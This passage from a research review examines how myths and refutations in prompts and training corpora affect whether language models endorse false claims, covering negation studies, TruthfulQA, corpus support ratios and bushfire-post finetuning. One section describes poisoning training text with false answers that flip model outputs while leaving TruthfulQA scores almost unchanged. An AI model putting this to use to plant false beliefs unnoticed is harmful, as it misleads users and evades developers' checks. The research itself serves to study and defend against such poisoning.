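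Hu and colleagues used an estimate of this settled state to predict whether the model would switch to the repeated answer. Their predictions were right 80–86% of the time on average across the six models. But their reported scores suggest that most models switched in most cases. If so, always predicting a switch would have been nearly as accurate. The measurements of the models' internal states are more direct evidence of convergence, since most layers had nearly stopped changing by 1,000 repetitions.

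Human truth ratings also levelled off after about nine repetitions in Hassan and Barber's experiment, but the resemblance may be superficial. The model levels off because it averages over text that is all in its prompt at once, while a person who meets a claim for the tenth time can only remember the first nine.

The two studies' results are consistent if prior knowledge limits the influence of repetition. One extra copy could reverse a choice between unfamiliar claims, but a thousand copies sometimes failed to override an answer the model already favoured. The studies also used different models and tasks, so this is only one possible explanation.

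### Reading a repeated claim and learning from one

People in these experiments must remember something from the exposure phase when they reach the test phase, whereas a model still has the exact statement in its prompt. Prompt experiments therefore have no counterpart to a week's delay, over which people forget where a claim came from or that somebody refuted it. The main worry about refutations depends on that forgetting. A model can still misinterpret a refutation, but "It is a myth that" stays in the prompt next to the claim.

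The effect of repetition in a prompt also ends with the conversation. Repetition in a training corpus changes the model's weights, so any effect it has carries over into every later conversation, including ones where nobody mentions the claim.

Repetition in a prompt is easy to confuse with repetition in training data, since researchers compare both with the same human effects. *CogBias* (2026) says that repetition in training data can make models confident in claims that are frequent but wrong, and compares this to the illusory truth effect. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined ten reward models, which developers use during post-training to score a language model's answers. For a prompt about the "best" thing, all ten tended to score common English words higher than rare ones as answers, and seven did so even for "worst". The study likens this to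 the mere exposure effect. The preference probably comes from word frequency in training text, and the study scored only single words, so it does not show that models are more likely to rate frequent claims as true.

Prompt experiments help judge how a chatbot will respond when a user keeps insisting on a myth, or when a search tool returns ten copies of the same false article. They are much less useful for deciding whether to keep refutations in a training corpus, partly because these studies presented the statements without corrections.

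Griffin and colleagues considered finetuning GPT-3 on the statements, without any ratings, and then asking about them in a fresh prompt, so that any effect would have to come from the changed weights. This design is closer to the corpus builder's problem. They thought it was worth investigating but set it aside because it seemed more like asking people about facts they had learnt at school than like the standard illusory truth experiment.

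## What a refuting sentence teaches a next-token predictor

Repetition in a training corpus affects a model through the loss, the number that scores each prediction during training. For one token, the loss is

L = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. If it gave 0.9, the loss is 0.105. The loss on a whole text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, and the training procedure adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers it.

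The network computes its probabilities from a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. Each training step pushes the correct token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to that token's probability. A correct token with a probability of 0.2 gets a push of 0.8, and one with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of only 0.1. If a model can already complete a claim, one more mention changes its weights very little, whether the text asserts the claim or refutes it.

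Over many texts, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. If a token follows a certain context in a fraction q of cases and the model gives it probability p, the average loss from predicting whether it appears is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is smallest when p = q.

### A corpus of 1,000 texts

The following corpus is invented. It contains 1,000 short texts about the 10% myth, and 400 of them reject it.

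| Type of text | Wording | Number of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | We only use 10% of our brains. | 600 |
| Refutation with the marker first | It is a myth that we only use 10% of our brains. | 250 |
| Refutation with the marker last | We only use 10% of our brains. This is false. | 150 |

If we treat "10%" as one token and ignore capitalization, it follows "we only use" in all 1,000 texts. At that position, refutations and assertions both train the model to predict "10%".

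An ideal predictor would assign each continuation a probability equal to its frequency after the full preceding text. The next table shows what it would learn from this corpus.

| Text so far | Continuation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| (start of the text) | "It is a myth that" | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| "It is a myth that we only use" | "10%" | 250 of 250 (100%) |
| "We only use" | "10%" | 750 of 750 (100%) |
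| "We only use 10% of our brains." | "This is false" | 150 of 750 (20%) |
| "It is a myth that we only use 10% of our brains." | "This is false" | 0 of 250 (0%) |

This predictor has learned the proportions in the corpus, so if it wrote new texts, 60% would assert the myth and 40% would refute it. But if a program cut each text off after the first sentence, 75% would state the myth with no sign that it is false.

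The frequencies also don't determine the model's answer in the most important case, where the context never occurs in the corpus. For example, if a user asks "What share of our brains do we use?" and that context is absent from the corpus, the answer depends on how the model generalises from similar text.

### Markers that come after the claim

Models of this kind read text from left to right, and each prediction depends only on earlier tokens. The loss on a refutation with the marker last therefore splits into two parts:

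L = −ln P(claim) − ln P(marker | claim).

In the 150 texts that end with "This is false", the marker comes after the claim, so it can't affect the loss on the claim's words. That loss is the same as for the 600 assertions, and it pushes the weights in the same direction. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) describes the same asymmetry in a method that adapts a model by training a small set of activations (the network's internal values) placed alongside the text. Activations at the beginning can affect everything after them, while those inserted in the middle can affect only the later part.

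The words of the marker do change the weights. After an unmarked statement, the ideal predictor gives "This is false" a probability of 20%, so its loss is 1.61 on each of the 150 refutations and 0.22 on each of the 600 assertions. The average loss is 0.50, which the predictor can reduce only if earlier text, such as the name of a fact-checking site, shows which kind of page it is on. The model learns from the marker that people often deny the claim, which could help if a user later asks whether the claim is true. It learns this in addition to the claim itself, which it was trained to predict as though nobody had denied it.

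Moving the 150 markers to the front would reduce unmarked statements from 750 to 600 without deleting anything. On real pages, a title such as "Ten myths about the brain" is a marker that comes first, and a verdict at the bottom of a fact-check is one that comes last. A title can lose its effect if developers cut a long page into blocks for training and the claim ends up in a later block than the title.

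*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that supports the argument about position. The researchers finetuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on short definitions made of a tag, an alias and the name of a famous person, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". One tag marked reliable definitions and another marked unreliable ones, and the model came to absorb new definitions more when they had the reliable tag. The researchers then tried all six orders of tag, alias and name.

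When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, the tags made a difference only in the two orders that put the name last, where the tag could affect the prediction of the name. When the order was alias, name, tag, the difference disappeared on this test and was weaker on questions like those in the training data. In the other three orders the alias came after the name, and the model did poorly whatever the tag. The researchers connect this to the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". So only one of the six orders isolates the effect of a late tag, and the tags were random strings, not ordinary words such as "false".

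### Why a marked claim can strengthen an unmarked one

For the ideal predictor, "We only use" and "It is a myth that we only use" are separate contexts. A million extra refutations beginning "It is a myth that" would not change what it predicts after "We only use" alone. A very large lookup table would behave this way, but it could not make predictions for a sentence it had never seen. A neural network can, because it uses the same weights for every sentence, so training it on one sentence also changes its predictions for similar ones.

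A very small model shows how this could happen. Let the probability of "10%" after "we only use" depend on two weights:

logit(p) = s + m·x,

where x is 1 if the marker "It is a myth that" comes first and 0 if it doesn't. The weight s applies to both contexts, and m applies only when the marker is present. Suppose that p starts at 0.2 in both, so that s is −1.39 and m is 0. The model then takes one training step, with a step size of 1, on a single refutation. Each weight rises by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

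| Context | Probability of "10%" before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| With the marker | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Without the marker | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The model has trained only on a refutation, but it now gives "10%" a higher probability in the unmarked context too. Real training uses much smaller steps and billions of weights, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism.

Further training can undo the change if the corpus contains unmarked text that conflicts with it, such as "We use all of our brains". The model then lowers s and relies on m to predict "10%" when the marker is present. The invented corpus has no such text, so "10%" is the right token with or without the marker, and the loss at that position does not train the model to separate the two contexts.

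The difference appears in the text after the claim. A page that asserts the myth may then advertise exercises that supposedly unlock the other 90%, while a refutation may describe scans that show activity throughout the brain. To predict these continuations, the model has to track whether the text accepts the claim. A refutation that explains the error should therefore provide more training signal than one that only says "false", although this is an inference from the form of the loss and not an experimental result.

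Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a small amount of such leakage. After the first round of training, their model did slightly worse on questions about aliases with unreliable definitions than on questions about aliases with no definition. The model had partly absorbed the false definitions, although doing so could hurt its performance on the training questions. The researchers think this probably happened simply because the alias and the name appear close together.

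Training on a claim marked as false has more effect on how a model predicts the unmarked claim when the network represents the two contexts similarly. A network that ignored the marker would treat every refutation as an assertion, so evidence on how models handle negation is relevant.

### Early evidence on negation

The best-known early result is in Kassner and Schütze's *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019), which inserted "not" or a similar word into thousands of fill-in-the-blank statements of fact and compared language models' answers to the original and negated versions. BERT-large, a Google model, completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and scored "fly" slightly higher in the negated version. It also filled in "Paris" both for the city where Marcel Oopa died and for the city where he did not die. On one set of Wikidata facts, BERT-large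 gave the same top answer to both versions 45% of the time, and a version of ELMo, an older model, did so 89% of the time.

Mentioning a word without making any claim about it could also change the model's answer. Given "Talk? Birds can", BERT-large answered "talk". In most of the fact sets tested, putting one of the model's top wrong guesses before the sentence lowered accuracy by more than 60 percentage points.

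Unlike the models behind chatbots, BERT is trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, so a marker after a claim can affect how it predicts the claim. Negated facts also differ from refutations. A model that completes "Birds cannot" with "fly" is wrong, but one that completes "It is a myth that we only use" with "10%" has correctly reported the myth.

The difference matters for attempts to change the loss. In *Understanding by Understanding Not*, Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) added an "unlikelihood" term, −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to a word that should not appear. The term rises from 0.22 when p is 0.2 to 2.30 when p is 0.9. They showed BERT a sentence followed by its negation, such as "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational soul", and penalised "soul" in the second sentence. Average errors on negated facts fell from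 9% to 4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the original facts. Applying the same penalty directly to refutations would make the model worse at identifying the myth, because it would lower the probability of "10%" after "It is a myth that we only use".

In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) gave left-to-right models negated facts such as "An expectorant isn't a type of" and measured what share of the probability on their top predictions went to words that made the sentence false. Within the GPT-Neo family, the smallest model, with 125 million weights, had the lowest share. The share was 0.083 for a related model with 6 billion weights and 0.172 for the much larger GPT-3. Truong and colleagues link the worse results of larger models to earlier findings that such models memorise more of their training text. When the true statement came before the negated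 one, errors rose sharply, because the models tended to repeat the preceding text.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Truong and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for newer models, after ChatGPT did well on a small sample of their hardest cases, but later work has not found that the problem disappeared.

### How newer models process negation

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six pretrained models, each with about 7 billion weights, that had not been finetuned into assistants. The test used 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each pair came with two candidate answers, such as "frog" and "dog", and a model was right if it gave the correct one the higher logit.

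They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which adding "not" moved the model's preference in the right direction. For example, a model might favour "frog" over "dog" by 20 to 1 in the prompt without "not" and by 2 to 1 in the prompt with it. The model still gets the second prompt wrong, but it has responded to "not".

| Model | Right on positive prompts | Right on negated prompts | Sensitivity | Right on negated prompts, late attention blocked |
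|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

On negated prompts, the models did about as well as guessing between the two answers, though they did not ignore the word "not". Zhou and colleagues traced many errors to attention in the later layers, which favoured words that often occur near "amphibian", such as "frog". The last column shows accuracy when they stopped those layers from drawing on the rest of the prompt. These figures are slightly inflated because they chose the best cut-off point for each model using the same prompts they tested it on.

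They also tested OLMo-2 checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply at first, then rose and levelled off. The model seems to have quickly learned the association between "amphibian" and "frog", before it could use negation well enough to override that association.

Zhou and colleagues then studied how models get negation right. In Llama-3.1-8B, information about "not" reached the position of the negated word by the fourth layer. The middle layers then produced something like a representation of the opposite, for example by promoting "solid" when the prompt contained "not gas". The researchers found evidence of this in more than 80% of examples, and evidence that the model suppressed the negated word in more than 30%.

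*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including two commercial ones, on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Across eight models, those that answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one 37–71% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Few people would ask such a question, so some models may have treated "not" as a typo, which would inflate the failure rate.

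Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues argue that the models suppress the original answer and promote a favoured alternative, and that the suppression fails when the original association is too strong. They finetuned Gemma 3-12B to shift its preferences more when it was more confident, and the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on similar questions and from 47% to 85% on other kinds. The unlikelihood loss from 2021 changed answers as often on similar questions, but only 54% of the new answers were of the right type, such as a city when the question was about a capital.

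The strongly held answers in this study were true, while a popular myth is a strong association with a false answer. If models handle both alike, the association between the words in a famous myth is relatively likely to override "It is a myth that" when a sentence refutes it.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that models' accuracy differed sharply depending on whether negation was expressed with a prefix such as "un-" or the word "not", even when the meaning was the same. "Untrue", "not true" and "a myth" may therefore affect a model differently when they appear in its training corpus.

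### Reading a negation and storing it

Reading a refutation in a prompt and learning from one in training are different abilities, because the words marking the claim as false are still available when the model answers only if the refutation is in the prompt. A model could correctly interpret "It is a myth that we only use 10% of our brains" every time it appears in a prompt and still become more likely to complete "we only use" with "10%" after training on that sentence.

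The two abilities are related, because a network that represents marked and unmarked contexts differently can change its predictions for one more than for the other. The 2026 findings suggest that models separate the two contexts only partly. In Gemma 3-12B, adding "not" changed the network's internal state in nearly the same direction regardless of the question's topic, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the mean change (1 would mean identical directions). When Yoon and colleagues removed this change, the original answer came back in up to 49% of cases. This resembles the small two-weight model, in which the marker adds to a part that both contexts share. However, both 2026 studies measured negation in the prompt, so they don't show how much of the effect of training on a refutation spreads to unmarked text. Experiments that finetune models on corrected falsehoods measure this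 more directly.

Kassner and Schütze tested storage on a very small scale. They trained a BERT model from scratch on equal numbers of positive and negative sentences about 200 invented subjects, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". For 70% of the subjects, the model saw all the sentences of both kinds. For the rest it saw only one kind, and they tested it on the other. A model that had learned what "not" means could have worked out "x is not bad" from "x is good".

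The model correctly completed 90% of the sentences it had seen. On unseen sentences, its accuracy was 20% according to the main results but about 50%, no better than guessing, according to the appendix. Either way, it had memorised the negated sentences without learning what followed from them. Kassner and Schütze suggest that the model fills blanks by drawing on similar sentences in its training text, and a negated sentence may most resemble a positive one. They also think negated sentences are too rare in ordinary text, but balancing the corpus did not solve the problem here.

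They then finetuned the same model to label sentences as true or false, and it got every unseen sentence right. It could learn the distinction when the training task required it, but had not learned it from predicting missing words. Chatbot developers also finetune their models on large numbers of questions and answers, which may have a similar effect. In tests by Truong and colleagues, a version of GPT-3 finetuned to follow instructions did much better than the original on most tasks that required reasoning about negated sentences, such as judging whether one followed from another. On one set, accuracy rose from 53% to 77%. The finetuned version was slightly worse than the original at completing negated facts.

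## How often myths appear in training text and how often models endorse them

A model trained only to predict text should tend to repeat misconceptions that are common in its training text, and a model that predicts text better should repeat them more often. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested this idea with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The questions were meant to elicit "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that are probable given the training text. Ordinary mistakes, such as getting 1,241 × 123 wrong, should instead become rarer as models learn their training text better.

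### TruthfulQA and a trend that has since reversed

Lin and colleagues tested four families of models and judged the answers themselves. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I don't know" passed. The most truthful model, the largest GPT-3 (175 billion weights) with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

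Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. Asked about smashing a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model produced only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

The way the researchers chose their questions explains part of this. They discarded draft questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, and 437 of the 817 questions passed this filter. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced the model Gopher, notes that this would lower that GPT-3's score. But the trend also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, which was not used in the filtering. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on these versions. Rewording the original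 questions barely changed the scores.

These results make imitation the most plausible explanation, and *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse, also classifies the finding as unwanted imitation. However, none of the tests measured how often the falsehoods appeared in the training text, so the link to frequency is inferred from the models' answers.

The trend no longer describes language models in general. *Safetywashing* (2024) found a correlation of 0.81 between chat models' scores on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and a measure of their general capability. The correlation was 0.70 among base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, so post-training can't fully explain the correlation.

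In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) examined 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, TruthfulQA scores fell as models grew to a certain size, then rose. That size ranged from 0.12 billion weights for OPT to 7 billion for Falcon. In the Phi and Qwen3 families, scores did not fall at any size tested. Amin attributes this to more carefully selected training text, but acknowledges that other parts of Qwen's training also changed. The turning points are rough estimates. The Falcon estimate rests on three models, and the Pythia estimate of 3.5 billion weights has a confidence interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion.

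*HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or outdated. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) looked for signs of this in another public test, MMLU. When the researchers replaced direct wording with indirect references in 100 questions, the accuracy of six models fell by an average of 7 percentage points. A high TruthfulQA score therefore doesn't prove that a model rejects misconceptions it hasn't seen in a test.

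### Fifty myths about psychology

*Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* used a different set of 50 statements, taken from a 2009 book on popular myths in psychology. They include the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. Koopman and Zuccon asked four models to label each statement true or false and then explain the answer. To test whether a passage in the prompt could change the answers, they also had a model write one passage arguing for each myth and one arguing against it, then included one of the two with the statement.

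| Model | Myths accepted, statement alone | With a passage for the myth | With a passage against the myth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8% | 51% | 0% |
| Llama 4 (17B) | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22% | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 41% | 8% |

The two human figures for comparison, 63% and 51%, come from a 2024 study of psychology students. The gap is large, but the test exaggerates it a little. Every statement on the list counts as false, so a model that tends to answer "false" would score well without knowing any psychology. Some items are also debatable. The list counts "psychiatric labels stigmatize and cause harm to people" as a myth, but many informed people would agree with that statement.

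Koopman and Zuccon conclude from the passages that the models' weights contain arguments for and against each myth. Training on a mixture of myths and refutations would enable a model to argue both sides. But a capable model can also write a persuasive paragraph for a claim absent from its training text, so the passages are weak evidence of what that text contained. Llama 4 is an exception because it accepted no more myths after reading arguments for them.

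Koopman and Zuccon can't tell why the models accepted so few myths, because the developers do not disclose the training data. Koopman and Zuccon suggest that the data may have contained more text refuting the myths than supporting them, or that the low acceptance may have emerged in some other way. The companies also select their data for quality and train their models to avoid harmful answers, and either practice could reduce how often the models accept myths. Koopman and Zuccon propose pretraining an open model such as OLMo 2 on controlled amounts of text for and against the myths.

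### Counting mentions and counting endorsements

Researchers can search the few large corpora that are open to inspection, usually by counting documents that contain certain words together. Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model answers trivia questions better when more of its training documents contain the relevant keywords. Counting works for trivia because most pages that mention both France and Paris agree about the capital. It works much less well for myths, because a page that mentions vaccines and autism may claim a link between them, deny it, or mention the two for unrelated reasons. In the invented corpus of 1,000 texts about the 10% myth, a keyword search would return all 1,000, although 400 reject the myth.

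Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, separated these cases for 12 disputed medical claims in three open corpora, called Dolma, RedPajama and C4. They used a search tool, What's In My Big Data, which counts the documents that match a query and also returns their text. The procedure had three steps:

1. Find all documents that contain both keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism".
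2. Examine some of them and keep up to 100 in which the keywords appear within 200 characters of each other.
3. Have GPT-4o label each of these documents as supporting the claim, opposing it, or unknown.

If s, a and u are the numbers of supporting, opposing and unknown documents in the sample, the support ratio is

R = s / (s + a),

and the estimated number of supporting documents in the whole corpus is

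N_support = s / (s + a + u) × ρ × N_total,

where N_total is the number of documents with both keywords and ρ is the fraction of examined documents in which the keywords were close together. For example, suppose that 200,000 documents contain both keywords, that the keywords are close together in a fifth of those examined, and that the sample has 30 supporting, 60 opposing and 10 unknown documents. Then R is 33% and N_support is 12,000. A count of mentions would have given 200,000.

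The table gives the results for Dolma, with the support ratio in RedPajama for comparison. The study does not report opposing counts, so those in the table are calculated from the support ratios and supporting counts and are approximate.

| Keywords | Supporting documents, Dolma | Opposing documents, Dolma | Support ratio, Dolma | Support ratio, RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy, arthritis | 330 | 170 | 66% | 54% |
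| Fluoride, cancer | 5,000 | 3,200 | 61% | 56% |
| Gerson (a diet-based therapy), cancer | 7,200 | 6,600 | 52% | 57% |
| Antiperspirant, breast cancer | 1,800 | 2,400 | 43% | 47% |
| Vaccines, autism | 46,000 | 100,000 | 31% | 25% |
| Ivermectin, COVID | 27,000 | 63,000 | 30% | 35% |
| Mask, oxygenation | 390 | 950 | 29% | 33% |
| Chelation, autism | 990 | 3,300 | 23% | 24% |
| Chelation, cancer | 780 | 3,100 | 20% | 0% |
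| 5G, COVID | 7,000 | 47,000 | 13% | 4% |
| MMS (a bleach solution), autism | 120 | 1,900 | 6% | 5% |
| Vaccines, microchips | 330 | 7,900 | 4% | 10% |

The claim that vaccines cause autism has by far the most supporting documents, but opposing documents outnumber them by more than two to one. The claim that magnets help arthritis has less than 1% as many supporting documents as the autism claim, but few documents contradict it. The microchip claim has as many supporting documents as the magnet claim, but 24 opposing documents for every supporting one.

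Jia and colleagues compared these figures with the answers of models trained on the corpora. The support ratio was a better predictor of how readily the models endorsed a claim than the number of supporting documents. The magnet and fluoride claims had the highest support ratios across the corpora, and none of the three models tested (OLMo, Alpaca and Flan-T5) denied either. Jia and colleagues conclude that even an infrequent disputed claim can spread into a model's answers if the corpus does not debunk it enough.

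This is the best published evidence that refutations in a corpus help, but it is correlational and covers only 12 claims. People may write fewer refutations of claims that sound plausible, and models may endorse plausible claims for reasons unrelated to the ratio. For example, many people would find a link between fluoride and cancer easier to believe than microchips in vaccines. The ratios are also too imprecise for the order of neighbouring rows in the table to mean much. With 100 classified documents, a ratio of 31% has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the margin is wider where GPT-4o labelled many documents unknown.

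Some documents also oppose a claim without carefully refuting it. Of the Dolma documents classified for the true claim that the MMR vaccine is safe and effective against measles, 17% opposed it, mostly because of personal anecdotes.

Counting meanings also helped in the other half of the study, on medical abbreviations. "CA" can mean cancer or California, so Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to estimate how many documents used each abbreviation in its medical sense. These estimated counts correlated with the models' accuracy on the abbreviations at 0.56 to 0.72, compared with 0.44 to 0.66 for raw counts.

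If the support ratio does influence a model, a filter can do harm even when it removes many endorsements of a myth. Suppose a filter removed half of the documents in Dolma that link vaccines to autism, but also removed 80% of the opposing documents by mistaking them for misinformation. About 23,000 supporting and 20,000 opposing documents would remain, and the support ratio would rise from 31% to 53%. These error rates are invented, but the classifiers that Gligorić and colleagues tested did label corrections as misinformation, in one case nearly all of them.

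Jia and colleagues suggest filtering by type of source, because the supporting documents came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and few came from peer-reviewed research. The paper did not report where the opposing documents came from, so it isn't clear how many refutations such a filter would remove.

### Changing the share of false statements

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the proportion of false statements in training text. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on new texts about 52 subjects. Each subject had a question, a true answer and a plausible false one, such as "cheetah" and "tiger" for the fastest animal. The texts imitated encyclopedia entries, news reports, forum posts, social media posts and academic writing. In each version of the corpus, a fixed share of the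 texts gave the false answer and the rest gave the true one.

| Share of texts with the false answer | False answers from the trained models |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

The ranges cover the four model sizes. According to the abstract, a share of 50–100% flips over 55% of answers, but the detailed results support this only for shares of 90% and 100%. At every share, roughly 25–35% of answers were ambiguous, matching neither the true answer nor the false one.

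About 7–14% of the unambiguous answers were false when 10% of the texts were false, and about 36–51% were false when half of the texts were. These shares are close to the frequencies in the corpus, as expected from the training loss.

But the relevant frequencies seem to be those in the new texts. The true answers had almost certainly appeared many times in the original pretraining data, yet the models still came to give the false ones. Counts over all of a model's training text may therefore predict its answers poorly if the last stage of training had a different mixture of true and false answers.

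The change was also sudden. Churina and colleagues followed each model's preference during training with the measure

ΔLL = ln p(true answer | question) − ln p(false answer | question),

which is negative when the model considers the false answer more probable. Preferences tended to stay stable for a long time and then switch quickly. When all the texts were false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, so a fact's familiarity did not protect it. When the researchers asked the same questions in Russian, correct answers also became rarer, but the models gave more ambiguous answers instead of settling on the false one.

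The poisoned models' scores on TruthfulQA hardly changed. Across TruthfulQA and an alignment benchmark, six of eight comparisons with unpoisoned models showed no significant difference. A developer who checked only TruthfulQA could easily miss that a model had started giving the wrong answer about the fastest animal.

These results probably overstate the danger for an ordinary corpus. The new texts covered only the 52 subjects, whereas any one myth is a tiny part of web text. The falsehoods were also invented errors about established facts, not popular myths with a long history of both support and refutation in the original training text. The largest model had 7 billion weights, and much larger ones may respond differently.

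The experiment also had no texts that stated a false answer in order to reject it. Jia and colleagues counted such texts as evidence against the claim, and their correlation suggests that this was right. But training on a refutation also trains the model to predict the words of the claim, which gives some reason to expect that refutations make a model more likely to endorse it, at least when the words marking it as false come last. An experiment that varied the shares of both refutations and false assertions could measure how much each affects a model's answers.

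## Training on false, corrected and neutral bushfire posts

In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a model on false posts about a real event, on corrected versions of those posts, or on unrelated text. The corrected posts seem to have replaced the false claim with the true one, without stating the false claim and rejecting it. If so, the experiment does not directly test whether corrections that repeat a myth teach it to a model.

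### The arson claim and the police figures

During Australia's 2019–20 bushfire season, Facebook users posted that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists, or had made over 180 arrests for arson. A police release of 6 January 2020, reprinted as The Beagle's *Police take legal action against more than 180 people* (2020), instead gave 183 as the number of people police had taken legal action against for bushfire-related offences since 8 November. The action ranged from cautions to criminal charges.

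*Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* (2021), by the fact-checking team of the Australian news agency AAP, reports that police had charged only 24 people over alleged deliberately lit fires. They had taken action against another 53 for allegedly breaking a total fire ban and 47 for dropping a lit cigarette or match. The posts changed the number from 24 to 183 and described charges over alleged offences as arrests for arson.

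Some of the confusion came from the press. On 7 January, *The Australian* ran a headline about an "arson arrest toll" of 183, which covered five states. The Press Council, which handles complaints about Australian newspapers, accepted that readers might have thought an unusually high number of arsonists had been arrested that season. It found no breach of its standards, partly because the article gave the New South Wales figures separately and states define arson differently. According to *Climate change 'clearly' fuelled Australia bushfires* (2020), an official inquiry later attributed only 11 of the fires in New South Wales to arsonists trying to start a bushfire, and many of the largest to lightning.

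### Three sets of training text

Tian and Rizoiu continued training a language model on 256,000 tokens of text. In one condition, that text included 100 passages repeating the false arson claim, which took up 4,500 tokens, or 1.76% of the total. The second condition replaced these passages with corrected posts, and the third replaced them with neutral background text. The researchers ran each condition with three random seeds, which determined the choice of background text, for nine models in total. The main text of the paper calls the original model Qwen3.5, but the appendix identifies it as Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights.

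All nine models were also trained on some true passages about other bushfire offences, including the fact that 183 people had faced legal action. The neutral models' training data included the number 183 but not the false posts. These models are much like the people in human experiments who never see the myth.

Each model then answered 12 prompts asking for summaries, interpretations, opinions or public briefings about the fires. None stated the false claim, and only two mentioned arson. Two annotators, who did not know which model had written which answer, marked whether each answer asserted that people had been arrested for arson. They did not count denials or quotations that the model did not endorse, and they agreed on every answer.

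| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | By training run (12 answers each) | Answers with a wrong number of people charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 5, 2 and 8 | 17 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 1 in each run | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 1 in one run, 0 in the others | 2 of 36 |

Training on the false posts increased how often models asserted arson arrests. All three models trained on them did so more often than any of the other six. If the training text made no difference, this would happen by chance once in 84 times. The effect was strongest for public briefings, where seven of nine answers asserted arson arrests after training on the false posts and none did after training on the corrected or neutral posts.

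Models trained on corrected posts often kept the right legal wording but gave the wrong number, such as 14 people charged instead of 24. They gave wrong numbers about as often as models trained on false posts. Models trained on neutral posts did this much less often, probably because they rarely mentioned charges.

An answer could avoid asserting arson arrests and still be poor. For example, one neutral model described bushfire activity on 6 January 2020 as low. The annotators also judged whether each answer responded to the question, but they agreed only 52.5% of the time, so Tian and Rizoiu did not use those judgements.

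### Why three answers against one show little

Three assertions after corrected posts and one after neutral text are weak evidence that corrections do slight harm. If each of those four assertions were equally likely to come from either condition, a split at least this uneven would occur about 62% of the time.

Assuming the 36 answers per condition are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 2% to 22% after corrected training and about 0.1% to 14% after neutral training. The data are therefore compatible with no effect of corrected posts, a small benefit, or a rate several times higher than after neutral text. If the true rates were the observed 8.3% and 2.8%, an experiment would need about 260 answers per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 12 prompts per training run, that means at least 22 runs per condition, and probably more because answers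 from the same model tend to resemble one another.

The comparison between false and corrected posts is much stronger, at 15 answers against 3. It shows that a model trained on accurate posts is less likely to repeat the arson story than one trained on false posts. This would help a corpus builder who could rewrite every false page, but it does not show what happens when a corpus contains both false pages and pages refuting them.

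### Whether the corrected posts repeated the claim

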